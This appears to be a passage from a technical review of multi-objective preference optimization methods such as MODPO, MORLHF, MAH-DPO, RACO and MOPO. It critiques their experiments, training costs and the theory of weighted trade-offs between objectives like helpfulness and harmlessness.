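This task had no known true rewards, so the evaluation reused the learned reward models that MORLHF had been trained to maximize. For a given setting of the weights, no model at the same divergence can get a higher weighted reward from these reward models than a fully optimized MORLHF model. MODPO scored higher than MORLHF, so PPO must have fallen short of that optimum. This is decent evidence that MODPO is easier to optimize, but not that it gives better answers.

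More tuning of PPO might also have narrowed the gap, though it is hard to know by how much. The paper lists the same learning rate for all methods, and a rate that suits DPO-type training may not suit PPO.

Best-of-$n$ with only 12 samples scored well above the other baselines. Zhou and colleagues left it out of the main comparison because it selects answers with the same reward models that then grade them. That is reasonable, but the result is still informative because best-of-12 has a divergence of only about 1.6. Unless the MORLHF models diverged even less, they fell some way short of the best reward available to them.

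When most of the weight was on factuality or completeness, the models sometimes copied passages from the source text. Copying scores well on both measures but may not satisfy a reader who asked a question.

In another example, the question was who has scored the most goals in world football. With a weight of 0.9 on relevance, the model gave a short answer that credited two different men with the most international goals in men's football. The paper presents this answer as an improvement because it is less wordy. It probably is more relevant, but a relevance reward isn't designed to penalise the contradiction.

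The three-objective experiments used ten settings of the weights. MODPO's front dominated MORLHF's with both real and random preference labels, and by a large margin with the real ones. These experiments show that MODPO can handle a third objective, but they used the same task and the same kind of evaluator as the two-objective experiments, so they don't address the weaknesses of those experiments.

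### Selected checkpoints and training cost

The plotting procedure makes the fronts look better than those a typical training run would produce. Testing every tenth of an epoch gives up to 30 versions of each model, or 180 for a safety front with six weights, and the plots show only those that lie on a front. This selection favours versions that scored well by luck.

Both methods went through the same selection, so it doesn't obviously favour MODPO. But a method with noisier results would gain more from it, and the repeated runs varied the weights rather than the random seeds. Choosing the versions on one set of prompts and reporting their results on another would have removed most of the problem.

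The difference in training cost is much clearer:

| Task | MODPO, GPU hours per model | MORLHF, GPU hours per model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 ± 0.1 | 13.8 ± 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Question answering | 9.4 ± 0.2 | 34.0 ± 0.5 | 3.6 |

At these rates, a safety front of six models takes about 24 GPU hours with MODPO and 83 with MORLHF. The ratio depends on the hardware and how efficiently the PPO code generates text, but some gap should remain because MODPO generates no text during training.

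DPO soups needs even less compute. Zhou and colleagues say that a MODPO run takes about as much compute as a DPO run, so the two models that DPO soups needs would take about 8 GPU hours, and adding more preference weights would take almost no extra compute. A developer who wants many trade-offs would have to decide whether MODPO's better front justifies at least three times as much training.

### A comparison with multi-head DPO

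Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, used MODPO as a baseline for their method, multi-action-head DPO (MAH-DPO). MAH-DPO trains a shared network with a separate output layer, or head, for each objective. Each head learns by DPO from its own objective's preference pairs. To generate text, the user can, without retraining, select one head or take a weighted average of the heads' scores for each possible next token, using any weights.

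Averaging these scores also averages the heads' log-probabilities, apart from a normalization at each token. By the same algebra as for DPO soups, fully trained heads would therefore give approximately MODPO's optimum. Any large difference between the methods is more likely to come from training than from their objectives.

The most relevant experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness on UltraFeedback, with between 50,800 and 59,200 pairs for each. Reward models trained on the same dataset scored the answers. The table shows averages over three runs:

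| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| DPO on all pairs pooled | 0.604 | 0.306 | 0.201 |
| DPO soups | 0.613 | 0.322 | 0.215 |
| MODPO | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 |
| MAH-DPO, equal weights | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 |
| Multi-objective PPO | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 |

MODPO beat DPO soups on all three values, though the difference in helpfulness was tiny. MODPO scored about 0.02 lower than MAH-DPO on each value. The standard deviations were below 0.01 for all three methods, so the gaps between MODPO and MAH-DPO are probably real.

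The PPO baseline maximized the equally weighted sum of three normalized rewards. It scored highest on helpfulness but below the original model on honesty and truthfulness. Shen and colleagues see this as a reason to keep the objectives separate during training. However, normalized rewards with equal weights don't necessarily have equal influence, and other weights might have produced a more balanced model.

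#### What the MODPO baseline was

It isn't clear how Shen and colleagues implemented MODPO. They describe it as combining objectives with weights during training, but don't name the labelled objective or the reward models that supplied the margin. They also describe it as combining the objectives' DPO gradients in a single output layer. That description fits loss weighting better, since MODPO's auxiliary objectives only change the size of the gradient steps. The baseline may still have used the correct loss.

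This matters more for their other two experiments, which used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one, they trained the model to give correct and engaging mathematical solutions. In the other, they trained it as a programming tutor for accuracy and engagement, and scored its messages by simulating the student's next reply.

| Method | Maths accuracy | Maths engagement | Tutor accuracy | Tutor engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
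| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.730 | 0.592 | 0.679 | 0.347 |
| DPO on all pairs pooled | 0.725 | 0.716 | 0.704 | 0.446 |
| MODPO | 0.728 | 0.737 | 0.705 | 0.360 |
| MAH-DPO, equal weights | 0.725 | 0.873 | 0.689 | 0.451 |

In mathematics, accuracy barely differed between methods, but MAH-DPO scored far higher for engagement. Most of this gain seems to have come from the part of the network that the heads share, because the head trained only on accuracy pairs scored 0.867 for engagement, almost as high as the engagement head's 0.884. DPO soups, which isn't in the table, scored 0.726 and 0.735, about the same as MODPO.

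For tutoring, MODPO raised accuracy but left engagement close to its level after supervised fine-tuning and well below ordinary DPO's, possibly because it hardly trained on engagement. There were 1,000 pairs per objective, and MAH-DPO used batches of 256 and two epochs. With those settings, MODPO would have taken about 8 steps on the labelled objective's pairs, while DPO on the pooled data would have taken about 16. If accuracy supplied the labels, engagement would have affected training only by changing the size of those 8 steps. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the results and suggests that MODPO needed more training here before it could be judged.

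#### Conflicting labels and human checks

Shen and colleagues also ran a test on 7,500 UltraFeedback pairs for which helpfulness and honesty favoured different responses. The original model's scores are identical to those in the main experiment, so these pairs were probably the training data rather than new test prompts.

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.580 | 0.304 |
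| DPO on all pairs pooled | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| DPO soups | 0.607 | 0.350 |
| MODPO | 0.613 | 0.339 |
| MAH-DPO, equal weights | 0.612 | 0.353 |

MODPO's disadvantage against MAH-DPO nearly disappeared. The two tied on helpfulness, and the gap in honesty was only slightly larger than MAH-DPO's standard deviation of 0.010. DPO soups scored higher than MODPO on honesty but lower on helpfulness. This is surprisingly good for soups, because one would expect parameter averaging to work worst when the two models have learned opposite preferences from the same pairs.

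Pooled DPO did far worse than no training. A side effect of the training, such as probability moving to poor responses outside the dataset, is a more likely cause than a compromise between opposite labels. Labels that cancel out should leave the model near its reference.

The automatic scores were checked more carefully than in the MODPO paper. For mathematics, the same Qwen model had produced the engagement labels and judged the results, so Shen and colleagues repeated the evaluation with GPT-4o. They also asked three people to judge answers to 100 problems. By majority vote, 87% of MAH-DPO's answers were engaging, compared with 64% of the original model's. The human check didn't include MODPO's answers, so the comparison between MODPO and MAH-DPO still depends on automatic scores.

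### Other baselines called MODPO

Some results published under the name "MODPO" do not use the loss of Zhou and colleagues. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports "MODPO" results for Llama 2 Chat 7B, but the baseline is what the paper calls the "CDPO realization of MODPO". CDPO comes from separate work on controllable preference optimization, which Yang and colleagues group with methods that write the desired reward values into the prompt. It is a different algorithm from that of Zhou and colleagues, which subtracts a margin inside the loss.

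The following results are not evidence for or against MODPO, although they show the expected pattern and could easily be mistaken for a replication. The baseline had an average win rate of 69.0% on Anthropic's dialogue data and used 406 GPU hours, compared with 63.8% and 1,892 GPU hours for MORLHF. MetaAligner, a separate model that rewrites another model's answers, reached 80.8% in its 7-billion-parameter version.

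The AMoPO comparison is more relevant, though it covers only one weight. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* used MODPO on seven pairs of objectives to study the effect of the weights rather than to rank methods.

The largest model in these comparisons is the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, used in the AMoPO experiments. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024, so even the 2026 comparison used models well behind the best available. Larger models might change the ranking in either direction, because they could represent the weighted optimum more accurately but could also memorize single labels sooner.

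## Setting the weights when objectives agree or conflict

Objective weights matter most when the objectives favour different responses. If the more correct answer is nearly always the more helpful one, a single model can serve everybody, and a developer has no reason to train several with different weights. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez asked whether a developer can tell before training which objectives need a range of weights. Theirs is the most detailed study so far of how MODPO behaves when objectives agree or conflict.

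### Two measurements before training

One measurement, the conflict rate, is the share of response pairs whose preference labels differ between the two objectives, excluding pairs with a tie on either objective. It requires only the labels. For the other measurement, the reference model answers 400 prompts, and a reward model called ArmoRM scores each answer on both objectives. The correlation between the two sets of scores indicates whether answers that do well on one objective also do well on the other.

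Tsoi and Dönmez paired helpfulness, which was always the labelled objective, with each of seven other objectives. Four of these came from human ratings in HelpSteer and three from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback. For verbosity, they trained some models towards longer answers and others towards shorter ones, which made eight settings in total. In each setting, they trained MODPO models at five or six helpfulness weights between 0.1 and 0.9 and used ArmoRM to compare every model with the reference model.

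The table gives the number of weights at which both objectives improved. The column for greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, gives Tsoi and Dönmez's own count. The last column compares only the mean scores they report for a second way of generating answers, so it ignores statistical uncertainty.

| Second objective | Score correlation | Conflict rate | Both improved, greedy decoding | Both improved, repetition control |
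|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.98 | 2.7% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Coherence | 0.91 | 6.7% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Complexity | 0.10 | 20.2% | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| More verbosity | −0.16 | 22.6% | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Concision | 0.16 | 77.4% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Honesty | 0.85 | 18.1% | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Instruction-following | 0.88 | 16.4% | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Truthfulness | 0.81 | 19.2% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

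With greedy decoding, the HelpSteer results match the measurements. At a helpfulness weight of 0.1, training for correctness raised the correctness score from 0.636 to 0.706 and the helpfulness score from 0.621 to 0.702. Oddly, the helpfulness score was highest at the lowest helpfulness weight and fell to 0.668 at a weight of 0.8.

A possible reason is that the labels contain no noise, so the loss keeps falling as $h$ grows. On a pair with no margin, a logit of 5 requires $h = 5w_k/\beta$, which is 5 at a weight of 0.1 and 40 at a weight of 0.8. A higher helpfulness weight may therefore push the model further from its reference, where answers get worse. This is a guess, because Tsoi and Dönmez didn't report KL divergence, but average length did rise from 257 to 317 words between those two weights.

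Concision traded off against helpfulness, as expected from their conflict rate. Average length rose from 41 words at a helpfulness weight of 0.1 to 217 words at 0.8. In HelpSteer, the more helpful response was usually more verbose, but among the reference model's own answers, helpfulness and verbosity had a slight negative correlation. About 40% of those answers repeated a four-word sequence, so extra length may often have been repetition.

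Comparing a trained model's scores with the reference model's is an imperfect test of whether objectives conflict. Training can improve a poor reference model on both objectives even if they conflict strongly, because the model starts well inside the Pareto front. In the concision runs, a weight of 0.4 gave slightly better mean scores than the reference model's on both objectives, though the gain in helpfulness was only 0.007.

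### Long and repetitive answers

On UltraFeedback, the second objective fell at every weight even though all three score correlations were above 0.8. For honesty, the score dropped from 0.532 to between 0.392 and 0.424.

Much of this seems to come from how the models generated text. The reference model's answers averaged 234 words, while the MODPO models' averages ranged from 599 to 972, and around nine in ten of their answers repeated a four-word sequence. Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the answers with a repetition penalty and a block on repeated four-token sequences. The UltraFeedback models' answers became 59% shorter, and their scores rose by an average of 0.14 for helpfulness and 0.13 for the second objective. The HelpSteer scores hardly changed on average.

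With repetition control, both mean scores were higher than the reference model's at every weight in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were concision and truthfulness. Truthfulness has the lowest correlation and the highest conflict rate of the UltraFeedback objectives, but complexity has a much lower correlation and slightly more conflict, and it still improved together with helpfulness. Correlation and conflict rate therefore identify extreme cases, such as correctness and concision, but don't distinguish among objectives with conflict rates near 20%.

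Tsoi and Dönmez avoid concluding that the UltraFeedback objectives are compatible. Repetition control changes the wording and content of answers as well as their length, and ArmoRM, whose training data included both datasets, scored everything. ArmoRM may penalize repetition more than people would, or the new answers may be better.

They suggest that GPT-4's ratings track length more closely than human ratings do. The comparison between the datasets can't establish this, because the two sets of runs also differed in base model and amount of training. The HelpSteer models trained on about 8,000 of 49,000 pairs, and the UltraFeedback models on about 3,200 of 345,000. Each model had one random seed.

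Two further results suggest that length also matters in training. When Tsoi and Dönmez discarded examples longer than 512 tokens, which removed about two thirds of the HelpSteer pairs, correctness and helpfulness improved together only at weights up to 0.4. They also retrained the auxiliary reward model for instruction-following only on conflict pairs. At a weight of 0.1, average length fell from 714 words to 212, and the instruction-following score rose from 0.482 to 0.511, close to the reference model's score.

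### Weights between the trained models

A developer who has trained models at a few weights may still want a model at a weight in between. Tsoi and Dönmez trained Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness at weights 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, then compared two ways to match models trained directly at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. One was to select the model with the nearest weight, taking the lower one in a tie. The other was to average the LoRA parameters of the two neighbouring models.

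Averaging has some algebraic basis because $\beta h$ changes linearly with the weight at MODPO's optimum, so the average of two neighbours' log-ratios is exactly the optimum for the weight halfway between theirs. As with DPO soups, averaging parameters only approximates this, but the approximation should be better for two neighbouring models than for two models trained on opposite objectives.

With the target of 0.5 excluded, the merged models differed from the directly trained ones by an average of 1.11 points in helpfulness and 1.18 in harm. Selecting the nearest model instead of merging gave differences of 1.06 and 2.32. The six original models spanned 10.7 points in helpfulness and 15.6 in harm, so the typical error from merging was about a tenth of the range.

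However, the directly trained models were not a reliable standard:

| Model | Helpfulness score | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.6 | 4.47 | 9.86 |
| Trained at 0.7 | 3.54 | 10.58 |
| Merged for 0.7 | 5.09 | 10.86 |
| Trained at 0.8 | 5.80 | 11.76 |
| Trained at 0.9 | 4.75 | 11.97 |
| Merged for 0.9 | 6.81 | 12.42 |

The model trained at 0.7 was less helpful and more harmful than the one trained at 0.6, and the same was true of the model trained at 0.9 compared with the one trained at 0.8. The merged models were much more helpful than the directly trained ones and only slightly more harmful. Some of the apparent error from merging is therefore probably variation between training runs, which can't be measured with a single seed. Merging seems a sensible default for filling gaps between the weights used in training, as long as the developer tests the merged model.

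### Can a weighted sum reach every compromise?

Weighted sums can miss some of the best compromises in problems that require choosing a single option. This limitation doesn't apply to language models, because they assign a probability to every response. The objection to weighted sums is still common. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026), for example, argues that fixed weights make balanced solutions inaccessible wherever the Pareto front isn't convex.

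Suppose one response scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, another scores 0 and 1, and a compromise scores 0.4 on both. With weights that sum to 1, the compromise always has a weighted sum of 0.4, while at least one of the other two has 0.5 or more. But a model that produces each of those two with probability one half has an expected score of 0.5 on both objectives, which is better than the compromise. The compromise is therefore not on the Pareto front for expected rewards, so the weighted sum doesn't miss a point on that front by excluding it.

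Expected reward is linear in the response probabilities, so mixing two policies mixes their expected rewards in the same proportions, and the achievable rewards form a convex set. KL divergence is convex, so the mixture's divergence is at most the weighted average of the two policies' divergences. Every best trade-off between expected rewards and divergence is therefore optimal for some choice of weights and penalty strength.

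This defence depends on judging a model by its average scores. A user sees one response, and half the time it would be the harmful one. A developer who prefers the compromise response every time needs a different reward, such as the lower of the two scores. MODPO can't compute that reward because the labelled objective has no explicit score. The random-label version can, because its margin can use any function of the rewards.

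Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, report that DPO with combined labels misses large parts of the Pareto front on synthetic problems. In one, the prompt $x$ and response $y$ are numbers between 0 and 1, and the rewards are $(x+y)^2$ and $\log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$. They compare DPO with a rule that picks the $y$ that maximizes the first reward while keeping the second above a threshold. At $x = 0$, this rule might pick $y = 0.5$, with rewards of 0.25 and −0.41. Choosing $y = 0$ or $y = 1$ with equal probability gives average rewards of 0.50 and −0.35, both higher. The example is therefore a good argument against weighted sums only if the policy has to be deterministic.

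The guarantee fails for a particular network, because the network may be unable to represent a mixture of two models that it can represent separately. In the one-parameter model from Gopalan and colleagues, the three responses have probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. With the scores above, both expected rewards are 0.47 at $\theta = 0$, and changing $\theta$ always raises one and lowers the other. Every value of $\theta$ is therefore on this model's own Pareto front.

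However, the two expected rewards add up to 0.93 at $\theta = 0$ and approach 1 at the extremes. Without a KL penalty, any choice of weights pushes the model to an extreme. If the reference model has $\theta = 0$, a penalty with $\beta$ above about 0.034 makes the balanced model best at equal weights. Nobody seems to have measured whether real language models have such gaps at the values of $\beta$ that developers use.

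### Methods that correct conflicting gradients

Training might also fail to reach the model that the weights define. Two methods from 2026 address this problem for models trained with one DPO loss per objective. Each batch then gives a gradient for each objective, and the gradients conflict when a step that lowers one loss raises another.

RACO, which Chen and colleagues proposed in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, starts with the weighted average of the gradients, $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$, and adds a correction:

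$$G = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\sum_i \min(p_i, w_i)\,g_i}{\big\|\sum_i \min(p_i, w_i)\,g_i\big\|}$$

An existing algorithm, CAGrad, chooses the coefficients $p_i$ to help the objective that would improve least. RACO adds a cap on each coefficient, equal to the user's weight, which stops the correction from favouring a minor objective too much. The constant $c$ sets the size of the correction. Chen and colleagues used values from 0.4 to 0.8, depending on the model.

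With exact gradients and a small enough learning rate, every limit point of RACO's training is provably a critical point of the weighted DPO loss. Ordinary loss weighting has the same critical points. RACO may take a better path or end at a different critical point, but it doesn't define a new compromise between the objectives. If $h$ can vary freely for each pair, the weighted loss has a single minimum, so both methods end there rather than at MODPO's optimum.

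Chen and colleagues give a small example with completely opposed objectives and weights of 0.05 and 0.95. After one step, the weighted loss was 0.39 with RACO and 0.42 with ordinary gradient descent. After 100 steps, it was 0.22 with RACO and 0.20 with gradient descent. Any advantage RACO has over loss weighting seems to depend on when training stops.

MGDA-Decoupled doesn't take weights from the user. At every step it finds the coefficients that solve

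$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_n\ge 0}\;\Big\|\sum_i c_i\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_i}{\mathcal{L}_i}\Big\|, \qquad \sum_i c_i = 1$$

and then updates the network with $\sum_i c_i\nabla\mathcal{L}_i$. Dividing each gradient by its loss gives more influence to objectives whose gradient is small relative to the loss that remains, which Vári-Kakas and colleagues treat as a sign that the objective is far from solved.

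A small step along the shortest combination of gradients lowers every loss, unless no such step exists. This guarantee applies to the rescaled gradients, but MGDA-Decoupled applies the coefficients to the original ones. Suppose the losses are 1 and 3, and the rescaled gradients have equal length and a cosine of −0.9. The coefficients are then equal, and the update raises the first loss. Such large differences between losses are probably uncommon because every DPO loss starts at $\log 2$, but the method doesn't guarantee that every objective improves at every step.

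#### One loss and one gradient

MODPO has no separate gradients to correct, because its auxiliary rewards only change the step weight on each labelled pair. The conflict still exists within its single gradient. Averaged over many labels, the derivative of the loss with respect to $h$ is proportional to $\sigma(z) - p$, which splits into two parts:

$$\sigma(z) - p = \Big[\sigma\big(\tfrac{\beta}{w_k}h\big) - p\Big] + \Big[\sigma(z) - \sigma\big(\tfrac{\beta}{w_k}h\big)\Big]$$

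The left bracket is the labels' contribution without a margin, and the right bracket is the margin's effect. For A against B before training, these have opposite signs, −0.23 and 0.45, and their sum of 0.22 moves the model towards B. Training stops when the two parts cancel, which is the compromise that the weights specify. A correction might help a network reach that point, but if it kept acting there, it would move the model away from the compromise.

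Chen and colleagues say that weighted losses necessarily favour some objectives at the expense of others. This is true of MODPO, whose weights are meant to control which objectives it favours. When no response is best on every objective, a method without weights also has to favour some over others. Vári-Kakas and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-offs in their results are inherent to each algorithm.

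#### What RACO's experiments compare

Chen and colleagues compare RACO with two baselines, but neither uses MODPO's loss, so the results don't show whether RACO is better than MODPO. One is DPO loss weighting, which they call "a MODPO baseline", although it is one of the methods that MODPO outperformed in its original safety experiment. The other is AMoPO, which they consider the best of the MODPO-style methods.

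Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B to write summaries that were both good and concise. They always labeled the shorter summary in a pair as the more concise one, so the objectives conflicted when the longer summary was better in quality, which happened in 60% of the 92,858 pairs. Across five settings of the weights, RACO had the best Pareto front of the three methods.

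The measure behind that front averages $\sigma(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x))$ for each objective over the same 2,000 held-out pairs. On a conflict pair, the two objectives prefer opposite responses, so the difference changes sign and the two scores add up to 1. Only pairs on which the objectives agree can raise the total. A better front by this measure could therefore come entirely from learning the agreement pairs more strongly, without a better compromise on the conflict pairs.

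Other experiments scored newly generated text, which avoids this problem. RACO also had a better front for quality and faithfulness on 2,000 Reddit posts. For safety, GPT-5.1 was instructed to prioritise harmlessness and compared answers from four models trained on BeaverTails. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons with the two baselines. At 0.5, three of its eight win rates fell to between 47% and 50%. These results suggest that correcting gradients helps when training on several DPO losses, particularly at unequal weights.

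The evidence for MGDA-Decoupled is weaker. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B on four UltraFeedback objectives, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the highest-rated response in the dataset. The method raised the overall net win rate (the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses) by 2.3 points for Gemma and 4.7 for Qwen. Its net win rates on individual objectives were only 0.3 to 1.4 points higher than those from weighting the DPO losses equally. The significance tests compared each method with the untrained model rather than with equal weighting.

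Vári-Kakas and colleagues point out that objectives such as honesty and truthfulness may rarely conflict, so this dataset may understate the benefit. They excluded MODPO because it needs reward models. In their mathematical test problem, MGDA-Decoupled took 265 steps, compared with 1,201 for equal weighting. Both objectives had the same optimum, so the test measures speed when no compromise is necessary.

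### Bounds in place of weights

A developer may find it easier to specify the result they want than to choose a weight. Agnihotri and colleagues ask what weights such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean to a user. Their method, MOPO, maximizes one objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds.

A bound on an auxiliary objective corresponds to a weight. Suppose the developer wants the best labelled reward subject to an average auxiliary reward of at least $b$:

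$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r_k] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[r_a] \ge b$$

Introducing a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ turns this into maximizing $\mathbb{E}[r_k + \lambda r_a]$ with the same KL penalty, so the optimum is $\beta h = \Delta r_k + \lambda\Delta r_a$. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ gives MODPO's optimum with weights of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and a KL penalty of $\beta/(1+\lambda)$. The corresponding MODPO loss on each pair is simply

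$$-\log\sigma(\beta h - \lambda\,\Delta r_a)$$

In the A/B/C example with $\beta = 1$, bounds on average harmlessness give the following models:

| Bound on harmlessness | $\lambda$ | Equivalent harmlessness weight | Probabilities of A, B and C | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.58 |
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.33, 0.49, 0.18 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.17, 0.61, 0.22 | 0.94 |
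| 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.57 | 0.03, 0.71, 0.26 | 0.77 |

A bound can protect against some scale errors in the auxiliary reward. The reference model's average harmlessness in this example is 0, so the bound of 0 means "no worse than the reference model". If every harmlessness score were four times too large, the bound would still be 0 and $\lambda$ would be a quarter as large, so training would produce the same model. With a fixed weight, harmlessness would have too much influence.

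The bound applies to average harmlessness, so it doesn't rule out harmful answers. With a bound of 0.5, the model still gives harmful response A one time in six. A bound can also be too high for any policy to meet, which in this example means above 1.

To use bounds with MODPO, a developer has to find a $\lambda$ that satisfies them. At the optimum, the average auxiliary reward for a prompt rises with $\lambda$ at a rate of $\mathrm{Var}(r_a)/\beta$, where the variance is over the model's own responses. This rate is never negative, so the developer can raise $\lambda$ when the model misses the bound and lower it when the model exceeds the bound comfortably. Each new $\lambda$ requires another training run and new responses to score. The constrained method of Dai and colleagues makes similar adjustments within a single reinforcement learning run.

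MOPO also adjusts $\lambda$ during training, but works from a fixed dataset of preference labels without a reward model. Its thresholds are win rates, which are easier to interpret than weights. For example, a threshold of 0.6 on harmlessness requires the model's answers to win at least 60% of harmlessness comparisons with answers from the policy that generated the data. Because the estimated win rates contain errors, a model that appears to meet a threshold might miss it in use. MOPO therefore applies the threshold to a pessimistic estimate, which it gets by reweighting the data to make the objective look worse while staying within a set distance of the reference model.

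Agnihotri and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter models outperformed the baselines. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) also traces a Pareto front by varying the threshold on harmlessness. Varying a threshold can therefore produce a range of models, much as varying the weights does, and the developer still has to decide how much harmlessness is enough.

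### One model for every weight

Putting the weights in the prompt also avoids training a separate model for each setting. Gupta and colleagues do this with multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO), the method that samples two responses and labels the one with the higher weighted score as preferred. A single model learns to respond to many combinations of weights, and the user changes the trade-off by editing the prompt. On Anthropic's dialogue data and Reddit summaries, they report better results than reinforcement learning and parameter averaging. MO-ODPO needs a reward model for every objective and must generate responses throughout training.

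A developer could also use MODPO's loss to train a single model conditioned on the weights. For each preference pair, the developer could draw a weight at random, add it to the prompt and compute the margin from stored auxiliary scores. The gradient contains the factor $\beta/w_k$, so steps at a weight of 0.1 would be nine times as large as steps at 0.9, other things being equal. Multiplying each pair's loss by $w_k$ would remove this imbalance without changing the optimum for any weight, provided the network can represent all of these optima.
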